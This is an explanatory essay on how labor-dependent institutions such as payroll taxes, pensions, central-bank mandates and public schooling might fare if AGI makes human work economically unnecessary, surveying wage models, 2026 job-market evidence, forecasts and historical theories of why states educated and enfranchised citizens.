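# Reforming governments, markets and central banks for an economy that no longer depends on human work

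## What existing institutions take for granted about people

Modern economic institutions developed while human work was scarce and valuable. Governments tax wages, schools prepare children for jobs, armies and ministries employ citizens, and central banks use the unemployment rate to help judge whether demand is too strong or too weak. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how well these institutions would work if machines could do the work instead, and which ones governments would have to change. Their proposals range from small changes in tax law to new ways of giving people an income.

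Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do. An AGI without a body could draft a lease but could not mend a roof. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) use the wider term "transformative AI" for machines, including robots, that can do virtually all economically valuable work.

Other definitions suit other purposes. The AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, whom the *ETAI White Paper* (2024) cites, reserved "transformative AI" for systems that bring about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in far less time. Because that definition includes upheaval, it is little use for asking whether upheaval would follow. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from human psychology. It leaves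 out physical skills and states that its score does not predict automation. It also requires a system to match people across the whole range of mental abilities, which matters little to an employer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that models tested in 2025 excelled in some areas but failed in others, such as long-term memory. A system with that weakness might still do much of a bookkeeper's job, so institutions that depend on paid work need a definition framed in terms of work.

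The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, land, patents and other assets that yield an income. A 2024 count by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, put the labor share of world income at 52.3 percent, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. Measuring the labor share is not straightforward, because a self-employed shopkeeper's earnings are partly pay and partly a return on the shop. The ILO includes the part of self-employed income that it attributes to work, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains.

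The US labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). This is a record low in a series that the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) traces back to 1947. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a different dataset and describes the share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Levels from different series are not very comparable, so the trend within a series is more informative. Labor still receives more than half in both series, so neither shows an economy that has stopped needing people.

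Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, describe two stages the economy might later reach. In a post-labor economy, human work matters little, but people still consume most of the output. In an AGI-centered economy, AI systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing share of it, in the form of data centers and power plants that serve more AI. They present the AGI-centered economy as a hypothetical, useful for testing whether a tax system would still work in it.

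### Six roles

People matter to institutions in at least six roles: as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or officials, consumers, borrowers and savers, and voters.

A large part of the case for spending on mass schooling today is that pupils will grow up to hold jobs and make the country more productive. Much social insurance also depends on people having jobs. Korinek observed in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that people qualify for retirement benefits by working for several decades and for unemployment benefits by losing a job. In many countries, health benefits also come with employment.

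Payroll-funded pensions depend on people earning wages, because deductions from current workers' pay fund the pensions of those who have retired. In the United States, payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal tax revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood. If wages shrink, less money comes in, and fewer young people build up the work record that would entitle them to a pension later.

States conscript soldiers and employ officials because they need them, and that need gives soldiers and officials some power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot push its police and army too far while they come from the population it rules, because soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Officials also have some discretion in applying the law. An army of machines would spare young people the draft, but it would also remove the restraint that human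 soldiers place on the government.

Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US GDP, a figure Kulveit and colleagues cite, and most consumers get their money from work. Central banks with an employment mandate, a legal duty to promote employment, also take it for granted that people work. The US Federal Reserve has this duty alongside keeping prices stable. Prices tend to rise faster when nearly everyone has a job, and more slowly when many people are out of work and spending is weak. Economists call this pattern the Phillips curve, and Korinek expects that they would have to rethink it once machines do most of the work. Even in a post-labor economy, though, people would go on buying most of the output, provided they got money some other way.

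Mortgage lenders offer several times a borrower's annual pay because they expect that pay to continue for decades. People who plan to save throughout their working lives make the same assumption. Doubts about future wages would therefore affect borrowing and saving before wages disappeared. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists extra saving by worried workers among the forces that could lower interest rates.

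Unlike the other institutions, elections give an unemployed person the same vote as an engineer. A fall in the value of work therefore doesn't change anyone's right to vote, though it may change how much a government has to fear from ignoring the result.

A single salary serves four of these roles at once, because the same person works for it, pays tax on it, spends it and repays a mortgage with it. A collapse in wages would therefore affect schools, pensions, central banks and lenders together, and a reform that helps one might not help the others. A monthly payment to every citizen, for example, would keep shops in business but put nothing into a pension scheme that depends on payroll deductions.

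### What one more worker is worth

Korinek traces workers' special standing to a fact about production and expresses it in three formulas, one for each economic age. In each, Y is output, A is the level of technology, and F is the rule for combining inputs. The formulas differ only in their inputs.

Before industry, the formula was

Y = A F(T, L)

where T is land and L is labor. The amount of land was fixed and technology barely moved. One more farmhand on the same fields enlarged the harvest, but by less than the farmhand before. Population rose until the last worker produced just enough to live on. One more worker was then worth his or her own keep and nothing beyond it, and in that narrow economic sense, Korinek writes, the marginal human was dispensable.

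Industrialization put capital where land had been:

Y = A F(K, L)

Here K stands for machines and buildings. People can keep adding to these while the number of workers grows slowly, so each worker has more and better equipment and adds more to output. Labor became the bottleneck in production, and its value rose as output in advanced countries grew roughly twentyfold, so governments gained a good deal from each additional skilled worker.

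With AGI and capable robots the formula becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M counts the machines that can do what workers do, AI computing power and robots alike. The plus sign carries the argument. People and machines enter as one sum, so a unit of human work adds exactly as much as a unit of machine work, and no employer has a reason to pay more for it. Korinek expects the value of labor, and wages with it, to diminish as machines accumulate.

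The formula supports the claim about people's share of earnings more firmly than the claim about their wages. People's share of what the combined input earns is L / (L + M). If machines did 99 units of work for every unit done by people, people would collect one percent, however rich the economy became. The wage falls if M grows faster than K, because each worker, human or machine, then has less equipment to use, but it could hold steady or even rise if K and A keep pace. The formula does rule out a wage higher than the cost of a machine that does the same job, and nothing keeps that cost above what a person needs to live. In the Bank of England keynote, Korinek calls labor "reproducible" in both the farming age and the age of AI. But when farm wages fell too low to live on, hunger shrank the workforce and pay recovered, whereas hunger would not reduce the number of machines competing with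 people for work.

This is an extreme case. The formula treats machines as perfect substitutes for people. Korinek also assumes that robots able to do any physical job follow soon after AGI, while granting in a footnote that they will probably take longer than five years. If machines don't take over some jobs, for technical reasons or because customers want a human being, then L remains a separate input in the formula and one more worker may still be worth a great deal.

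### Formal and practical ties

Elections, constitutional rights and courts that hear complaints against the government formally bind a state to its citizens. The state also depends on citizens in practice, above all for taxes, skills and obedience. Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between explicit and implicit ways in which people keep institutions aligned with their interests, and suggest that the implicit ones may matter more. Autocracies make this plausible, because a dictator who faces no free election still has to staff a security service and worry about uprisings and coups. Democracies rely on cooperation too, since most people pay their taxes and follow the law without constant coercion.

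Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay series, that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and affect who stays in power, formally through votes and practically through the threat of revolt. On their account, states pay for good schools, roads, reliable courts and safety nets because they need productive citizens, and without that need they would lose the reason to pay. Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but expect incentives to shape them in the long run.

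Most of the debate is about institutions' practical ties to people, because AGI would leave the formal ones in place. Korinek notes that current law requires lawmakers, judges and company officers to be human. But a human judge could read out a ruling that an AI system wrote. Korinek expects many doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer" of this sort, and thinks societies may eventually relax the rules.

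The main dispute is whether formal ties can hold without practical ones behind them. A pessimist would say that a right is roughly as secure as the harm a government would suffer by violating it, and that this harm shrinks once the government can do without the people concerned. But judges and civil servants have habits and loyalties of their own, and Drago and Laine themselves cite Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely since. Nobody can settle the dispute by observation yet because, as Kulveit and colleagues write, we have never seen the practical ties absent. The nearest cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tax their people little, but even they hire people as soldiers and officials.

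### Amend or rebuild

Three questions therefore apply to every institution that depends on people: what it assumes about them, what fails if that assumption stops being true, and whether an amendment would be enough or lawmakers would have to rebuild the institution.

Some parts of an institution may be easier to reform than others. A payroll-funded pension depends on wages for revenue and on work records to determine who is entitled to what. If total wages fell sharply, lawmakers could amend the law to fund pensions from another tax. But without work records, someone would also have to decide anew who is entitled to a pension, and on what basis. A central bank's employment mandate looks easier to change, since a legislature can delete it from the statute, but the bank would still need another way to gauge the economy's spare capacity. Korinek suggests measuring how intensively firms use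 their capital, including computers and robots, and adds that central banks would need new models and perhaps a new objective. Market rules may need deeper changes. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize a chapter by Hadfield and Koh, writing that everything from contract law to market oversight requires fundamental redesign if AI agents are to negotiate with one another at machine speed.

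Reforms on this scale have precedents. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax of the early twentieth and the value-added taxes that spread later, and describes each as a response, sometimes belated, to a major shift in the economy. The governments behind those reforms still needed their people's work and taxes, but a government that waits until AGI has arrived might not. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that legislators should tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Korinek and Lockwood would begin shifting taxes from wages to consumption now, but they think that taxing AI's capital too early, before AI systems act far more autonomously, would be counterproductive.

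## How much human work AGI might leave

If people kept plenty of well-paid work after AGI arrived, most existing institutions could continue with modest changes. Economists disagree about how likely that is. They differ over what machines will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt them.

### A machine that works for $4 an hour

Suppose a machine can do bookkeeping for $4 an hour, and does it as well as a person who earns $30 an hour. A firm that keeps paying $30 will lose customers to rivals that rent the machine, so the wage for that work cannot stay above $4. Bookkeepers could keep their jobs at $4, since the firm would have no reason to prefer the machine, but most would look for something else. In the past they could usually find work that machines were unable to do. AGI with capable robots would be able to do that work too, so the price of using the machines would also limit what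 those jobs pay.

The value of a $4 hourly wage also depends on prices. Korinek disputes some technologists' expectation that AI will make everything cheap. He argues that only relative prices count, and that computers, robots and human work may all become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. A bookkeeper earning $4 an hour might then struggle to pay the rent even if software were free.

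Machine time may, however, be too valuable to spend on bookkeeping. If an hour of it earns $50 designing drugs, its owner will not rent it out for $4, and a bookkeeper can charge anything up to $50. This principle of comparative advantage, which some commentators cite as a reason not to worry about wages, protects them only while machines are scarce. As owners build more machines, they run out of $50 uses, and the most a bookkeeper can charge falls towards the cost of running a machine. Korinek adds that comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trade, but does not determine how much each will gain in future. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, yet the combustion engine wiped out much of their economic value.

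### Wages can rise before they fall

Wages need not fall steadily on the way to AGI. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can at any time do every task up to some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has.

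The tasks complement one another, as driving and unloading do in a delivery business. Cheap automated driving makes each unloader more valuable, because more vans arrive. It also pushes unloaders' pay down, because former drivers move into unloading. Wages rise while people still have many tasks to move into, because the gain in productivity outweighs the added competition for jobs, but they fall once few tasks remain.

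Korinek and Suh work out where labor stops being scarce. It happens when the share of tasks that machines can do, Φ, reaches

Φ = K / (K + L)

where K is capital and L is labor, in units that do equal amounts of an automated task. With equal amounts of capital and labor, the threshold is one half. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, it is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In an example with that much capital and strongly complementary tasks, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and shortly afterwards they drop by about 85 percent. Up to that point, a worker in this economy would have seen automation bring nothing but raises.

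But people save and build more machines, which moves the threshold further away, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some tasks always remain for people, the parameter values in the paper imply that wages keep growing in the long run as long as firms automate less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages grow fastest when firms automate 9 percent a year. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real threshold.

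Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
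| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a range AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so they are assumptions rather than results. The bout of automation is the most awkward case for planning reforms, because a government that scrapped its wage-based institutions in year five might want them back in year ten.

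Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, because the resource limits investment. When they let AI speed up research, better technology raises everyone's output, and wages can rise again after a collapse.

### A vanishing share of a larger economy

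Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy in which AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could leave at a fixed level. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and moving goods, while supplementary work includes hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back everything else. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but wages for it would not rise forever, because firms would automate it too if pay rose above the cost of the computing that could replace it.

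Comparative advantage does not prevent this. Restrepo points out that in the textbook theory of trade, a very large country trading with a small one makes both goods itself and sets their relative price. Here, machines would correspond to the large country and human workers to the small one.

Wages therefore stay below a ceiling while output grows without limit, and the labor share tends to zero. Restrepo compares the computing power of brains and machines, citing estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain, 10²¹ for all the world's computers today, and as many as 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. If computing reached 10⁵⁴, people's share of income would be too small to notice. Today, eight billion brains together still have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all computers, which suggests that the collapse in the labor share could be a long way off. But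 it could come much sooner than this comparison implies, because a machine rarely needs a whole brain's worth of computing to do a job. Korinek and Suh note that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before. Individual workers could still lose heavily. The argument is that some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy their total pay outside the zone can't be lower than what they would produce inside it. Restrepo accepts that this fails if the zone needs land or energy, because it would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

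This result differs from Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models assume different economies before AGI. In Restrepo's, there is no computing power and people do all the work. In Korinek and Suh's, workers begin with a large stock of machines that already makes their work more valuable. After full automation, their wages fall to what they would have earned if machines could do nothing. To keep their present standard of living, people moving to the zone would therefore have to take a lot of machinery with them, which most workers do not own.

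In Restrepo's account, the transition depends on whether computing power or software limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If firms have plenty of computing power but are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of one occupation, while people in jobs that machines can't yet do earn large premiums.

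### Jobs that might stay human

Korinek lists eight reasons why employers and customers might still want people after AGI, and considers four of them temporary: slow adoption, tacit knowledge, trust and law.

Several barriers to automation would only delay job losses, though in some trades the delay could be long. Firms need time to build and install machines. Competition shortens this delay, so Korinek expects machines to replace consultants and car workers before government employees. Tacit knowledge, which no manual contains, would protect a restorer of antique clocks until a robot had practiced enough. Once one robot had learned the trade, its owner could copy the skill to others. Customers' trust in machines will probably grow as younger people replace older ones.

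Law fits less well in this group. Korinek expects legislatures to relax the rules that reserve some positions for people, but voters could keep such rules permanently if they accepted the lost output. Korinek and Suh estimate that loss for a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the limits have no effect until about year 14. After that, wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the lost output grows every year and eventually amounts to almost all the economy could have produced.

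Korinek's other four reasons concern what people want from one another. Parents may prefer a human carer for their children, and patients may prefer a therapist who has felt pain. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last if AI were sufficiently better, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child the best medical AI because it lacked a human touch. This argument is convincing for diagnosis but less so for comforting patients. Soccer and ballet depend on human performers because spectators want to see what a human can do. But a few performers can entertain a very large audience, so this demand preserves few jobs. Religion may preserve more, since many believers would not accept a sacrament from a machine.

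The last reason is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Korinek argues that only people can be the final judges of whether a system does so, because the task requires human preferences rather than intelligence. This role may well last, but people can give their judgment without being paid for it, as millions of voters do in elections.

When customers insist on a human provider, the price of machines doesn't limit the wage. If such services took 30 percent of all spending, and all of that money went to the people providing them, the labor share would be 30 percent however cheap machines became. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible. Much therefore depends on how much of a growing income people would choose to spend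 on one another's time. Korinek thinks demand for human providers would shrink as choosing them meant giving up more and more quality. Restaurants and live music suggest that people will pay for human company when a cheaper substitute exists, but today's customers mostly pay out of their wages. If wages collapsed, the owners of machines would have to do most of the buying.

### The case for slow diffusion

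The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, whose widespread effects took decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the slower process of organizations learning to use those products. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until their owners rearranged the building, workflow and workforce around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can do serious harm, and they expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising and controlling AI systems.

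They have since explained in a follow-up guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a joint article with forecasters who expect AGI much sooner, they agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The dispute is therefore partly about whether such a system is close, and partly about how fast organizations can reorganize. Stronger models alone do not settle the second question, although AI might help firms reorganize faster than they did for electricity.

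Surveys of firms give this view some support. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, found that 67 percent of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI early in the year, but only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains. The main obstacle, named by 38 percent of firms, was a lack of uses for it. The some 7,000 firms surveyed expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment. In the United States, about a quarter of businesses use AI, and more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The French sample leaves out the smallest firms, as well as shops and wholesalers, so its higher figure does not show that France is ahead. Both figures count firms that use AI only for a few emails.

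### The job market in 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the group where models could do the most. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

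Young workers did worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners and did not lay off more workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

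Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

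Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This is close to the American pattern. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting hired in highly exposed occupations, but that workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. The change dates from after 2019, so it may have begun before generative AI was widely used.

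Statistics Canada is more doubtful. Its *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. A later study by the agency, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also dropped in jobs with little exposure. A weak economy could produce that pattern even if AI had no effect. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms still use it only modestly.

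The fall in hiring looks real, and AI probably explains some of it in the United States, but it is weak evidence about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect stable employment and pay, though these also fit the early years of Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, in which wages rise slightly before they collapse. A sustained fall in the pay of experienced workers in exposed jobs would be much stronger evidence that AI is substituting for workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found no such fall; so far, firms have adjusted hiring rather than pay.

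### Dates

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published later that month, but he also saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

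The dates refer to different events. An AI that outperforms every AI researcher can't necessarily do physical work such as unloading vans, and full automation would also require robots, factories to build them and firms willing to buy them. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for AI research and Erdil's for the economy as a whole. Even 2040 is not far off for lawmakers, since it falls within the term of a 30-year mortgage signed today and well before today's new graduates retire.

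### Three outcomes

Institutions would face different problems in each of three outcomes.

AI may remain a tool that takes over many tasks but leaves people enough work that labor stays scarce and pay roughly follows output. Some of that work may be left to people only because customers prefer them or laws require them. Korinek and Suh describe this outcome in their business-as-usual scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like it for decades. Some occupations could still shrink quickly, and a burst of automation could keep wages low for several years.

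Pay need not be low in a post-labor economy in which people still consume most of the output. Restrepo argues that average pay could hold steady while labor's share of national income fell from more than half to a few percent. Households might then be able to live on their wages for some time after payroll tax revenue had become too small, relative to the economy, to support the programs that depend on it.

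Ordinary investment could be a step towards an AGI-centered economy. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, a fully automated economy eventually puts 56 percent of its output into replacing machines and adding new ones. Households in their model own the machines and save to consume more later, so human consumption keeps growing along with output. The economy would become AGI-centered if AI systems used a growing share of output for their own expansion, leaving a shrinking share for human consumption.

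## Why governments educated and enfranchised their populations

Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and Drago and Laine expect such a state to lose its reason to pay for schools. Both groups assume that rulers once offered schooling and votes because they had a use for educated and cooperative people.

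Historians and social scientists disagree about why governments educated and enfranchised their populations. Rulers may have wanted soldiers and taxes, or skilled workers for industry. They may also have wanted to avoid a revolt. That last motive could remain even if AGI ended governments' need for people's work, because people who add nothing to economic output can still revolt.

### War and taxes

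Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), traced much of modern citizenship to the demands of war. Rulers needed men, food, weapons and money, and had to get most of these from other people. Taking them by force met resistance, which made it slow and expensive, so rulers also bargained. In return for taxes and recruits, they confirmed rights, called assemblies and eventually paid pensions. The bargaining intensified when states stopped relying on hired mercenaries and began to raise mass armies from their own populations. Tilly also observed that many states that became independent after 1945 could skip this bargaining because they got their weapons from a superpower or their revenue from exports such as oil. Their armies grew strong without comparable concessions to civilians.

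Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why even a ruler with plenty of force has reason to bargain. Checking every taxpayer is expensive, and people pay more readily if they believe that the government keeps its promises and that their neighbors are paying too. Levi called this compliance "quasi-voluntary" because anyone who refuses still risks punishment. A parliament can therefore increase a king's revenue while limiting his power. But goodwill is valuable to a treasury only when taxpayers are numerous and hard to monitor. If most revenue came from a few dozen owners of data centers, the tax office could audit each of them and would lose little revenue if everyone else resented the government.

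In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of 20 countries over two centuries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a related bargain in taxation. Extending the vote did little to raise top tax rates, but wars fought by mass armies raised them steeply. The top US income tax rate went from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. The state had drafted ordinary young men while some business owners profited from the war, so politicians could argue that fairness required conscripting wealth too. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that this argument will return, because armies with precise modern weapons already need far fewer soldiers.

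Rulers also had military reasons to build schools. A recruit who can read orders and speaks the national language is more useful, and one who has learned patriotism may fight harder. Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and military rivalry*, tested this with 150 years of data from European countries and postwar data from a larger set of countries. Countries under military threat invested more in education, which fits Tilly's argument. Democracies responded more strongly to threats but invested less than other states, all else equal. Their lower investment counts against the view that voters were the main force behind schooling.

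War doesn't explain the timing of some famous school laws. Prussia made primary school compulsory in rural areas in 1763, at the end of the Seven Years' War, but the political scientist Agustina Paglayan points out in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) that Frederick II had already approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began. France passed its first major primary school law in 1833, in peacetime. Latin American governments built school systems even though only about a quarter of the region's wars from 1810 to 1900 were between states.

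### Industry's need for skills

Factory owners had a more direct reason to educate workers. *Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) argues that European capitalists came to support public schooling because their profits depended on it. Marx, whose work the title plays on, expected falling profits to set capitalists against workers. Galor and Moav argue that falling returns on machinery gave the two classes a common interest in education.

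Their model starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A Kᵅ H¹⁻ᵅ

K is physical capital, H is human capital (the total skill of the workforce), A is the level of technology, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. As owners add machines to a workforce with fixed skills, each new machine earns less, while each unit of skill becomes more valuable. At some point a dollar spent on schools raises output as much as a dollar spent on machines. Galor and Moav show that this happens when

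K / H = α / ((1 − α) γ)

where γ is the amount of skill produced by the first unit of school spending. If α is one third and γ is one quarter, the threshold is two units of capital for each unit of skill. Below it, nobody in the model wants any public schooling. Even workers, who would pay none of the tax, prefer none, because taking money away from machines would cost them more in wages than schooling would add. Above the threshold, everyone wants schools, whoever holds political power.

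Two further assumptions explain why owners would pay for *mass* schooling. The first is that each person gains less from each extra unit of teaching, so teaching many people a little is more productive than teaching a few people a lot. The second is that workers are too poor to pay for schooling and cannot borrow, while a single employer who pays may lose the trained worker to a rival. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, complained to a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it for the benefit of others.

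English history fits this sequence fairly well. In 1841 only about 5 percent of male workers and 2 percent of female workers had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the state spent little on schools. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers led in only 10 of 90 classes of goods, which alarmed industrialists and politicians. W. E. Forster, the minister behind the Education Act of 1870, warned Parliament that British industry would fall behind foreign competitors unless the country quickly gave its workers an elementary education. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870 and 74 percent in 1900.

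Galor and Moav reject the alternative explanation that newly enfranchised workers voted for these schools. Working-class voters did not become a majority in all urban counties until 1884, when more than half of children were already in school. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Reform Act of 1867 had nearly doubled the electorate three years before Forster's act. The politician Robert Lowe, who had opposed wider voting rights, responded to the reform by urging Parliament to ensure that the country's future masters learned to read. Galor and Moav reply that enrollment was already rising before 1867. They also concede that votes may have affected who paid, since nearly all elementary schools abolished their fees only in 1891.

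To test the theory more directly, Galor and Moav studied how members of Parliament voted on the 1902 Education Act (the Balfour Act), which created state secondary schools. Of 562 members, 221 voted for it, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. Members from counties with more people in skill-intensive occupations were more likely to support it. Accounting for religion, for Scotland and Wales, and for party shrinks the estimated effect by more than half and leaves it significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. Votes largely followed party lines, with only 3 of 252 Conservatives voting against the act and only 19 of 209 Liberals voting for it. Galor and Moav argue that skill-intensive counties also elected more Conservatives, so adjusting for party removes part of the effect they want to measure.

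The measure of skill is a bigger problem. It includes shops, banks and the professions as well as engineering, so it may reflect the size of a county's middle class as much as the needs of its factories. The vote also came when three quarters of young children were already in primary school, so it is some evidence about why Britain built secondary schools but very little about why states began to educate the masses.

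The United States also fits the theory poorly. Local communities funded American schools, and employers had little reason to contribute because workers could move to another county. Enrollment in public secondary schools still grew seventyfold between 1870 and 1950. Employers' demand for skills probably contributed by creating jobs that parents wanted for their children. If so, industrialists' political support mattered less than the theory implies.

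If the theory is right, it gives the clearest warning about AGI. Owners in the model pay for schools because machines make skilled people more valuable. Galor and Moav note that whether owners and workers agree on school taxes depends on how easily capital can replace skill. If replacement is easier than the model's formula assumes, workers want higher school taxes than owners do. If machines could do everything a graduate can at a lower cost, owners would buy machines instead of paying for schools.

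### Fear of revolt

Extending the vote rarely gave rulers more skilled workers, and it usually led to higher taxes and more redistribution. The people who held power therefore seem to have acted against their own interests. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so to prevent revolution.

A frightened elite could offer money instead of the vote, but on this argument money wasn't enough, because protests fade. Once the crowd has gone home, the rich have no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this in advance. Suppose a revolution is worth 6 a year to workers, and the rich can hand over at most 10 a year. If workers can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, a promise to pay in those years is worth about 8 a year on average, and they accept it. If they can threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, the promise is worth about 1,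 and they would do better to revolt now. The vote lets them tax the rich even in years when they can't threaten revolt.

In this model, elites share power when the threat is serious but rare. If the threat is permanent, people can believe the elites' promises to redistribute, so who governs doesn't have to change. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while its elites kept control of the government.

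The revolutions of 1848 offer some support for the theory that governments extended the vote because they feared revolution. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how uprisings in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Fear of revolution is hard to measure inside a country, because a government may grant reforms before anyone riots. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighboring countries. In two samples of European countries from 1820 to 1938, they found strong support for the theory and some evidence that war also prompted reform. Sweden helps to separate the two causes, because it stayed out of the First World War but agreed to universal suffrage soon after revolution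 broke out in Germany in 1918.

Revolutions in neighboring countries could also have encouraged reform by persuasion, since they spread ideas as well as fear. The theory does not explain women's suffrage well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no one expected them to revolt.

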